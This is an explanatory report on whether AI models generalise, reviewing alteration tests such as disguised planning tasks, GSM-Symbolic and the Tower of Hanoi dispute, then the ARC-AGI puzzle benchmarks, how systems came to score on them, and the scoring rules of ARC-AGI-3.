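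The disguise was also incomplete. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. It lost 7 of the 104 tasks it had solved in those domains, and 7 of the 141 it had solved in the four domains it never recognised. If its score had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost a larger share of tasks in the ones it didn't recognise.

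Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This extra test-time compute may have partly made up for the tasks' unfamiliar form. A direct test would be to limit the reasoning and see whether scores fall more on the disguised tasks than on the plain ones.

This is strong evidence against the older claim that language models can plan only when the words are familiar, but much weaker evidence of general ability. The planner Scorpion Maidu can do nothing except plan, and its score doesn't fall at all. The names in the tasks were out-of-distribution, but planning itself may have been very familiar to the models.

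### School mathematics with new names and extra clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, used the same approach on GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. It turned problems into templates in which the names and numbers can change but the reasoning stays the same. For example, if Priya picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, she has 27. A variant might have Omar picking 31 pears and then 14. Other variants add an irrelevant detail, such as three of Priya's apples being slightly bruised. The answer is still 27, but a model that has learned to use every number in a school problem may subtract three and answer 24.

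The models of the time did worse when the numbers in a problem changed, and much worse when the problem contained an irrelevant clause. These changes could lower people's scores too, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder and people tend to assume that a question mentions a detail for a reason. Judging the drop in the models' scores fairly would require scores from schoolchildren on the same variants.

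Fresh problems are a milder check because they have no added traps. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues compared models' accuracy on GSM8K with their accuracy on a new set of similar problems that could not have been in the training data. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new set. If those models were typical, most of their success on GSM8K didn't depend on having seen the exact questions.

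All these results concern models from 2024 or earlier. *GIM* (2026), a collection of problems for testing current models, includes a newer example of a changed condition. In the traditional puzzle, a traveller has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others, which takes seven crossings. In the altered version, the raft has a weight limit, and the traveller also has a dove that provides some lift when held. Holding the dove, the traveller can take the wolf and the cabbage across together, return, and fetch the goat, so three crossings are enough.

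Four leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.796 out of 1 on this problem at their highest reasoning settings, with partial credit allowed. They therefore usually coped with the change at least in part, but one puzzle is very little evidence.

Competition mathematics has new exams every year, and models' scores on them can be compared with people's. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that human contestants did better on the AIME in 2025 than in 2024, while the models tested did worse. Since the human scores rose, it is unlikely that the models did worse because the 2025 exam was harder. The difference suggests that the 2024 questions, or discussions of them, were in the models' training data.

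### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, wanted tasks they could make harder without changing the rules. They used four puzzles, two of which became the subject of a public argument.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on top of a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. In the river-crossing puzzle, n actors and their n agents must cross a river using a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

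"The Illusion of Thinking" tested early-2025 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero as more were added. On the river crossing puzzle, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 moves. Reasoning models did better than the corresponding models without long reasoning on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed on large ones.

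Two further findings seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, despite having plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi puzzle even when the prompt gave a step-by-step procedure for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

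*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised several objections in reply. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with writing most of it. The most damaging objection was that river crossings with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three, so the original experiment had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, but the models could use only 64,000. In some cases a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models usually succeeded, though he said he ran too few trials for a firm result.

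The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. It also points out that most failures happened well within the length limit. Lawsen accepts this but thinks the models chose to stop early. But a model that writes an illegal move at around step 40 of 255 hasn't run out of space. Lawsen's programs don't settle the matter either, because the standard Tower of Hanoi program is in many textbooks, and writing it out may be the kind of recall that an alteration test should exclude.

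A better explanation for much of the Tower of Hanoi result is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

This looks like a collapse at around eight disks, even though the model is equally reliable at every step. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. It labelled ten disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work, and asked models for the first part of the solution. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also collapsed when they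 removed the randomness from its choice of words. However, a model without randomness can still make occasional mistakes.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar collapses on nine kinds of puzzle in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They reason that a system that truly follows a procedure should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula behind the table above, under which a constant error rate also produces a sudden drop, so you can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model is matching patterns or following a procedure with a constant error rate.

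Outside help can reduce errors of this kind. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses separate language model calls for each move and takes votes on the answer. It completed a task of more than a million moves, about as many as a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, without a mistake. Its designers had divided the task into single steps, so the result shows that models can reliably carry out a long procedure with help, but not that they can organise one themselves.

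Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed the problem of length in the Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. It did far better than the earlier models on river crossings that have a solution. It had little trouble when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle that had defeated those models, and it reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four.

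Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings but little thought, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are much shorter but few sequences of moves work. These small puzzles are more informative about what search contributes than a tall Tower of Hanoi is. A known procedure solves the tower without search, so failing at it is mainly evidence of unreliable execution.

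### The same programs in obscure languages

Sharma and Chopra changed the programming language in which a model had to write its answer. They set 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, to be solved in five languages deliberately designed to be awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands for working on a strip of memory. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Befunge-98 lays out its instructions on a two-dimensional grid. Each prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to pass six tests to count as correct.

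The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in any of the five other languages, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when it could run its program and revise it up to five times. With a single attempt and no solved examples, it solved two. No model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest in any of the five languages.

More sampling hardly helped. Across the five languages, GPT-5.4 solved 1.5% of problems with one attempt and 2.5% with eight. The tests were a good verifier, but the model almost never produced a correct program.

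Sharma and Chopra attribute the failure mainly to unfamiliarity. GitHub, the largest public store of code, lists 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck, 125 under Whitespace and 86 under Befunge-98. But the scores don't follow the same order. Of the three less common languages, the models did best in Befunge-98, which has the fewest projects, and they solved nothing in Whitespace. The design of the languages must therefore matter too. Anyone would find it harder to write a sorting program in Brainfuck than in Python, so the 89-point gap can't all be due to unfamiliarity. The most useful comparison would be with programmers who know Python but not these languages, and who get the same documentation and number of attempts as the models.

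But some of the mistakes are hard to blame on the difficulty of the languages. In Whitespace, the models often wrote visible characters, which the interpreter rejected. Avoiding this error only requires following a rule in the documentation, but that rule differs from nearly all the code the models had learned from.

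## The ARC puzzle tests and how systems came to pass them

François Chollet tried to design ARC puzzles that nobody could have practised, unlike alteration tests, which change familiar tasks. The first set, from 2019, is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Language models went from failing nearly all of these puzzles to solving nearly all of them, and many people regard this as the best evidence that search and reasoning lead to general ability.

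### A puzzle and its rule

Each puzzle has a few worked examples, usually three, and a test input. An example is a pair of grids, an input and an output, each with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs, then apply it to the test input to produce the whole output grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but the solver gets two attempts.

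*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the format with a puzzle in which a few coloured cells are scattered over a black grid. In the example outputs, each red cell has gained four yellow cells that touch its corners, and each blue cell has gained four orange cells, one above, one below and one on either side. A pale blue cell has gained nothing. A solver can use the other examples to check whether a cell's position determines its pattern. To answer the test, the solver copies the input and adds the same patterns around its red and blue cells.

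Language models normally receive the grids as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 4 for yellow and 7 for orange. The rule therefore becomes to put 4s diagonally next to each 2 and 7s directly next to each 1. The digits are arbitrary labels, but a model can detect numerical patterns in them that a person looking at colours would not see.

### What the design was meant to prevent

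Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the solution to one doesn't solve another. Three examples are far too few for a neural network to learn a rule by ordinary training. Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps hidden, so developers can't build the answers into their systems. Of the 1,000 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, 800 are public. Another 100 are "semi-private" because ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models, which means sending them to the companies' servers. The last 100 are fully private and are used to test contest entries on a machine with no internet access.

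The test requires little prior knowledge because its rules use only concepts that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. It is meant to measure developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither a system nor its developers have encountered before. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Entrants could still learn a little about the hidden puzzles from their scores. ARC Prize and its predecessors used the same private set in four contests and reported about 10,000 scores on it. If an entrant adds a routine for mirror images and their score rises by a point, the hidden set probably contains a mirror-image puzzle.

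ARC-AGI-2 has larger hidden sets, of 120 puzzles each, and more complicated rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists the main changes: rules with several steps that depend on one another, rules that apply only in certain contexts, and symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. In a harder version of the puzzle above, a key in one corner might give the colour for each pattern, and the solver might have to apply the rule only inside a frame and then slide the finished shapes to the frame's edge.

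More than 400 people tried the new puzzles, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The average participant solved 60%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 300 seconds on one of these puzzles, compared with about 30 on one from ARC-AGI-1.

### Searching for a program

The winning entry in the first contest, in 2020, relied entirely on brute-force search. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a shape or finding all the cells of one colour, and kept those that reproduced every worked example. It solved 20% of the private puzzles, while no entry based on neural networks scored above 1%.

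The puzzle with red and blue cells needs about six operations: find the blue cells, select the cells beside them and paint those orange, then do the equivalent for the red cells. A library of 100 operations, for example, allows a million sequences of three operations and a trillion sequences of six. Each further step multiplies the number by 100, so brute-force search can find only fairly short rules.

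However, short rules were enough to solve much of the test. No single entry in the 2020 contest solved more than 20% of the private puzzles, but together the entries solved 49%, all by some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues accept this as a flaw in ARC-AGI-1. A score below about 50% on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence of anything more than shallow search.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-written library with GPT-4o, which wrote about two thousand Python programs per puzzle and debugged the most promising failures. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private puzzles when asked directly for the answer and 43% with this search.

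But at comparable budgets, the search guided by a language model did not clearly outperform brute-force search, which had also reached 40% by then. GPT-4o could propose longer and more varied programs, but each one cost much more to produce. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, the score required for the contest's main prize. That is nearly 50,000 times as many as he used, and would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

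### Training on the puzzle at hand

The other advance of 2024 was *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Three examples are too few to train on, so the system makes more by altering them. It can rotate or reflect the grids to give eight orientations, and swap the colours to give 362,880 versions of each orientation if black stays as the background. The altered puzzle still has a consistent rule as long as the system changes every grid in the same way. For instance, blue cells that gain orange neighbours might become green cells that gain red ones.

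After training on these variants, the network predicts the test output directly, without stating a rule. The team that won the 2024 contest also compared its answers across altered versions of the test, favoured those that stayed the same, and scored 53.5% on the private puzzles. Another team scored 55.5% but couldn't claim the prize because it didn't publish its method. No system that predicted outputs directly with fixed weights scored above 11%.

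*arc tiny transformer models*, a set of networks published on Hugging Face, includes a 50-million-parameter network that solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles when it gave one direct answer. The same network solved 47.75% with test-time training, 128 candidate answers and two final guesses. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three changes.

Test-time training is a limited form of learning. The system makes a separate version of the network for each puzzle, so what it learns from one puzzle doesn't help with the next. The controlled comparison described earlier also suggests that such fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. The contestants had supplied much of that knowledge through practice puzzles, including a public collection of 400,000 artificial ones.

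Systems that wrote programs and systems that predicted grids tended to solve different puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best systems using only one of these approaches scored around 40% in each case, and all the top scores came from combining the two.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. At the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, 6 samples would cost about $26 per puzzle and 1,024 would cost about $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

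Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, called o3's result a genuine breakthrough. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. It can fetch and apply one that suits the prompt, but it can't combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He suggested that o3 can build such programs by searching among chains of thought, which serve as programs written in natural language, and he compared this to AlphaZero's tree search.

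He also said that this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. The published token counts come to about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the expensive setting seems to have produced more chains of the same length instead of searching more deeply. A model can also check its work and backtrack within a single chain, as DeepSeek-R1 does. The token counts are therefore consistent with a simpler system that had no separate program to direct its search, though they don't rule one out.

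The result is good evidence that more test-time compute helped, though 171 times as many samples added only 12 percentage points. It is harder to say how new the puzzles were to the model, because OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with. OpenAI also confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

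Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Even at its high-compute setting, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find very easy. The test was also nearing saturation, since many low-compute contest entries combined could by then solve 81% of the private set.

### Refinement loops and the rise on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 brought scores back down. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reports a score of 3.0% for the leading models of the time. ARC Prize's *GPT-5.6 Series* (July 2026) reports that the figure had reached 92.5%.

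*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the *refinement loop* as the main theme of that year's progress. In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly revises a draft, with feedback after each attempt. For example, a first program for the red and blue cells might put orange cells at the corners instead of the sides. Running it on the worked examples shows which cells are wrong, and the model gets this information before it writes the next version. One contestant, Jeremy Berman, used this method to evolve sets of instructions in plain English. Another, Eric Pang, evolved Python programs and built a library of useful pieces as he went.

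The clearest measurement comes from the company Poetiq, which built a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Software like this, which controls what a model sees and how it can use its attempts, is called a *harness*. Poetiq's harness raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The loop was specific to this type of task, so its builders supplied some of the knowledge of how to approach an ARC puzzle.

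| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, May 2025 | 3.0% | – |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.6 series, July 2026 | 92.5% | – |

Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had the highest score in early 2026, is a version of Gemini that reasons for much longer. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle it used 138,000 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro solved the same puzzle with 96. Not every puzzle needs long reasoning, and the short solution suggests that this one was either very easy for Gemini 3 Pro or very familiar to it.

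Vahdati and colleagues argue that every type of system lost a half to two-thirds of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and conclude that all types share a basic weakness in combining rules. Contest entries did show this drop, but in the same paper's figures Gemini 3 Deep Think fell only from about 96% to 84.6%. The later ARC-AGI-2 score of 92.5% makes a fixed limit even less plausible. Lower scores on ARC-AGI-2 are also partly to be expected because its puzzles are harder, taking people ten times as long.

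### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize has its own doubts about what these scores mean. Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still practise on puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could arrange this practice. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC format and tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers. The company then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. The process could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of rule in the hidden set.

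This is *dense sampling* of the space of tasks. It works for the same reason that training on five-digit sums covers nearly everything needed for eight-digit ones. The puzzle with red and blue cells may have a unique rule, but finding cells by colour and painting their neighbours would come up thousands of times in a large practice set, so a trained model would have much less to work out.

ARC Prize believes that models have been trained on ARC material, by accident or on purpose, partly because of a passage in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The model had received only grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet it referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC puzzles use for those digits. The model had therefore very probably been trained on ARC material and recognised the format.

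A model's knowledge of the ARC colour code, in which 3 means green, doesn't establish how much it practised on ARC puzzles. The public puzzles and hundreds of contest entries are on the internet, so a model could learn the code without any deliberate training on ARC. A model that knows the code still has to work out the rule of each new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much familiarity with ARC raises scores.

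mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by an independent researcher, goes further and suggests that recent gains probably depend mostly on the amount of artificial ARC data in training. One reason given is that base models still do badly on ARC-AGI-2, so the improvement must come from later training. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the weakness of base models as evidence for the importance of reasoning at test time. The same fact supports both explanations, because the later training teaches a model to reason and may also include ARC-like puzzles.

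To separate them, a company would have to train two copies of a model to reason, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and compare their scores on the hidden set. No company has published such a comparison for a leading model. Models also improved on disguised planning tasks over the same period. Those tasks have nothing to do with coloured grids, so this improvement is one reason to doubt that practice on ARC explains all of the gains.

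### Small systems that can do nothing else

Several systems that can only do grid puzzles now do well on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that passing it does not require general intelligence. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the grids as pictures and trained an image network only on ARC data, with further training at test time. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters and a vocabulary of 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for the layout. Training it from scratch and running the test took a little over four hours on one processor.

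| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | 20% | 4% | Chollet and colleagues |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | mvakde |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Vision ARC | 60.4% | – | Hu |
| Cognizant's model, 75 million parameters | 76% | 17% | Cognizant |

Most of these scores are on the public evaluation puzzles, whose answers are on the internet. That matters less than it would for a language model, because these networks learn only from the data their builders give them. But the builders could still have adjusted their designs to suit the public puzzles.

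These systems can't read a sentence or add up a bill, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't establish that a system has broad abilities. A person who does well on an unfamiliar reasoning test can usually do many other things, but a machine built for the test may not be able to.

Their success also shows that the puzzles have more in common than "every task is unique" suggests. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately rather than on all of them together, the score fell from 44% to 20%, so much of the network's success must have come from concepts that recur across puzzles. CompressARC, by contrast, starts with random weights for each puzzle, trains only on that puzzle, and looks for the shortest description of the examples. Its 20% score is low, but because it had no prior practice, it is a better example of learning from little data than many systems with higher scores.

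The builders disagree about why the small networks work. The Tiny Recursive Model, like the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, repeatedly revises its answer. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the earlier model's hierarchical design made little difference, while the outer loop of revisions helped a good deal, especially during training. mvakde replies that an ordinary transformer reaches the same score as the Tiny Recursive Model without such a loop.

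All these networks do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, so they don't explain large models' high scores on it. But a system can make some progress even on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system made entirely of ordinary code. It searches for programs by evolution, changing promising candidates and keeping the better ones, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It selects for programs that describe the examples both accurately and briefly. A program that simply stored the three output grids would fit them perfectly, but it would be far longer than one that painted the cells beside each blue cell orange.

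AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The leading reasoning models of May 2025 had scored 3.0%, but on hidden puzzles, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Case and Danger also joined AlexNot to NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

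A version of this method rediscovered equations from physics and biology in noisy data, so compression and search can work outside grid puzzles. But for the ARC puzzles, Case and Danger chose the detectors using what they knew about such puzzles, so some of the intelligence belongs to the programmers, as it did with ANALOGY in the 1960s.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A system can also produce the correct grid without finding the rule the designer intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the grid and state the rule in words, and compared their answers with those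 of people given the same task.

One puzzle required the solver to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the worked examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often and choose the one with the second smallest number. This happened to give the right answer, but changing the arbitrary numbering of the colours could have made it wrong.

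With access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people managed. But the rule given was unintended or wrong for about 27% of o3's correct grids, 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. So o3 found the intended rules less often than people did, although its score alone would suggest it had matched them.

The size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits, and people might use numerical shortcuts too if they worked from digits. A model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

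When the models received pictures instead of digits, the scores understated rather than overstated how well they grasped the rules. Using Python, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often understood the concept but made mistakes in reading or drawing the grid.

Because these three models date from 2025 or earlier, the percentages may not apply to current models. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models whose weights are public. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with three worked examples and ten test inputs instead of the usual one or two. A model using a shortcut may get one test input right by luck but is less likely to get all ten.

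The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Shortcuts and partly correct rules would produce this gap, but so would errors in applying a correct rule. A model that always found the right rule but made a mistake in one grid out of ten, on average, would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Without the models' stated rules or a human score on the same puzzles, the result shows that the models are unreliable but doesn't identify the cause.

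The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. They may have done better on the original puzzles because they had seen them in training, but the new ones may also be harder. For instance, the new counting puzzles show the count as coloured stripes laid over the grid, which may be less familiar than the separate bars in the original set.

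Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of abstraction inside the models. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after it had read the worked examples and checked which puzzles produced similar states. At the layer with the strongest effect, 73.4% of the time (chance is 50%) a puzzle was closer to one that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, than to one that used a different operation. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the model was not simply grouping similar pictures. Nobody has yet altered these internal states to see whether the model's answers change, so it isn't known whether the model uses the groupings to solve the puzzles.

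## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over its scores

By early 2026, ARC Prize believed that leading models had practised on large numbers of puzzles resembling its own. Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that a player has to work out by playing. The best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The dispute is about how much of its earlier thinking the model should be able to keep from one move to the next.

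### Games without instructions

Each game appears as a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

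In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to copy a picture shown in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before each dip. Anyone who tries the keys will see both effects within a few moves. It is harder to realise that the picture is the target and that rotating the container helps to match it.

Every game has at least six levels. The first introduces the controls, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. In the game ar25, an object's movements are mirrored on the first level, and on the second the player can also move the mirror line. The designers accepted that someone might beat a first level by luck, but they tested each game with up to a million random moves to check that random play didn't beat the later levels.

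ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for ARC Prize's contest. Because the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, practice on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, but the organisation's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better.

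A score on the public games is weak evidence. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people had made. Independent researchers usually have to use these games anyway, because the hidden sets are not available for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), for instance, tested its system on all 25 public games.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. For each completed level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of moves the system made. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

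S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the system completes the first k, its score for the game is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, S₁ + 2S₂ + … + kSₖ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

The final score is the average of E over all the games. Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 10 moves each, and an agent completes three of them before it gets stuck:

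| Level | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Level score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.6875, and dividing by 15 gives 11.25%. Completing three of five levels would have earned the agent at most 40%, however fast it was. The paper's formulas assume five levels, although the paper requires at least six. With a sixth level, the same play would score 8.0%.

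The 1.15 lets a system make up a little of what it loses on a slow level by being quick on another. The paper's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%.

The scoring formula counts only moves made in the game, so a system can reason for an hour or simulate thousands of moves before acting without lowering its score. This penalises trial and error in the game and favours systems that build an accurate internal model of it and search within that model. Trial and error can still earn some points. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest, a small network that learned which moves changed the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The leading language models scored below 1% at the full release, though on different games.

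The formula squares efficiency and gives early levels little weight, so weak performances all score close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first of seven levels in one game and earned 2.04% for it. A model would score about 0.50% overall if it cleared the first level of eight such games at human speed and scored nothing in the other 47.

To save money, the paper also limits systems to five times the human baseline on each level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a system that slow could earn at most 4% of the level's credit. But stopping a system prevents it from reaching later levels. If an agent took 60 moves on the first level of the example above and matched people on the other four, it would score 93.5% without the limit and 0% with it. Some people also start slowly. In cd82, two of the 11 players never got past level 2, but most of those who did went on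 to finish the game.

### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize announced the test with the claim that people score 100% on it. The designers tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco and left out those that fewer than two players completed. People can solve every game in the final set partly because of this selection, and the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person completes them all.

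ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game. All 10 people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

These figures probably understate what people can do. Players had up to 30 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Players received $5 for each game they finished, on top of a fixed fee of more than $100, so it made sense to abandon a hard game for an easier one. The designers excluded the most obvious cases of players doing this.

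momom2, a forum commenter, objects that the scoring guarantees a high human score, punishes anything below it and can't register superhuman play. The second and third points follow from the formula. The guarantee applies to the claim of 100%, though not to the individual players, most of whom would score well below it. The result does establish that people without special training can solve every one of these games at first sight, which no AI system could do in March 2026.

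Published descriptions of the human baseline also differ. At release, it was the second-best player's move count on each level. ARC Prize then changed it to the median player's, because a single lucky run could make the baseline unreasonably low. Its documentation specifies the "upper median" of those who completed the level, so with four players the third-best sets the baseline. Its later post on Astra refers only to the median.

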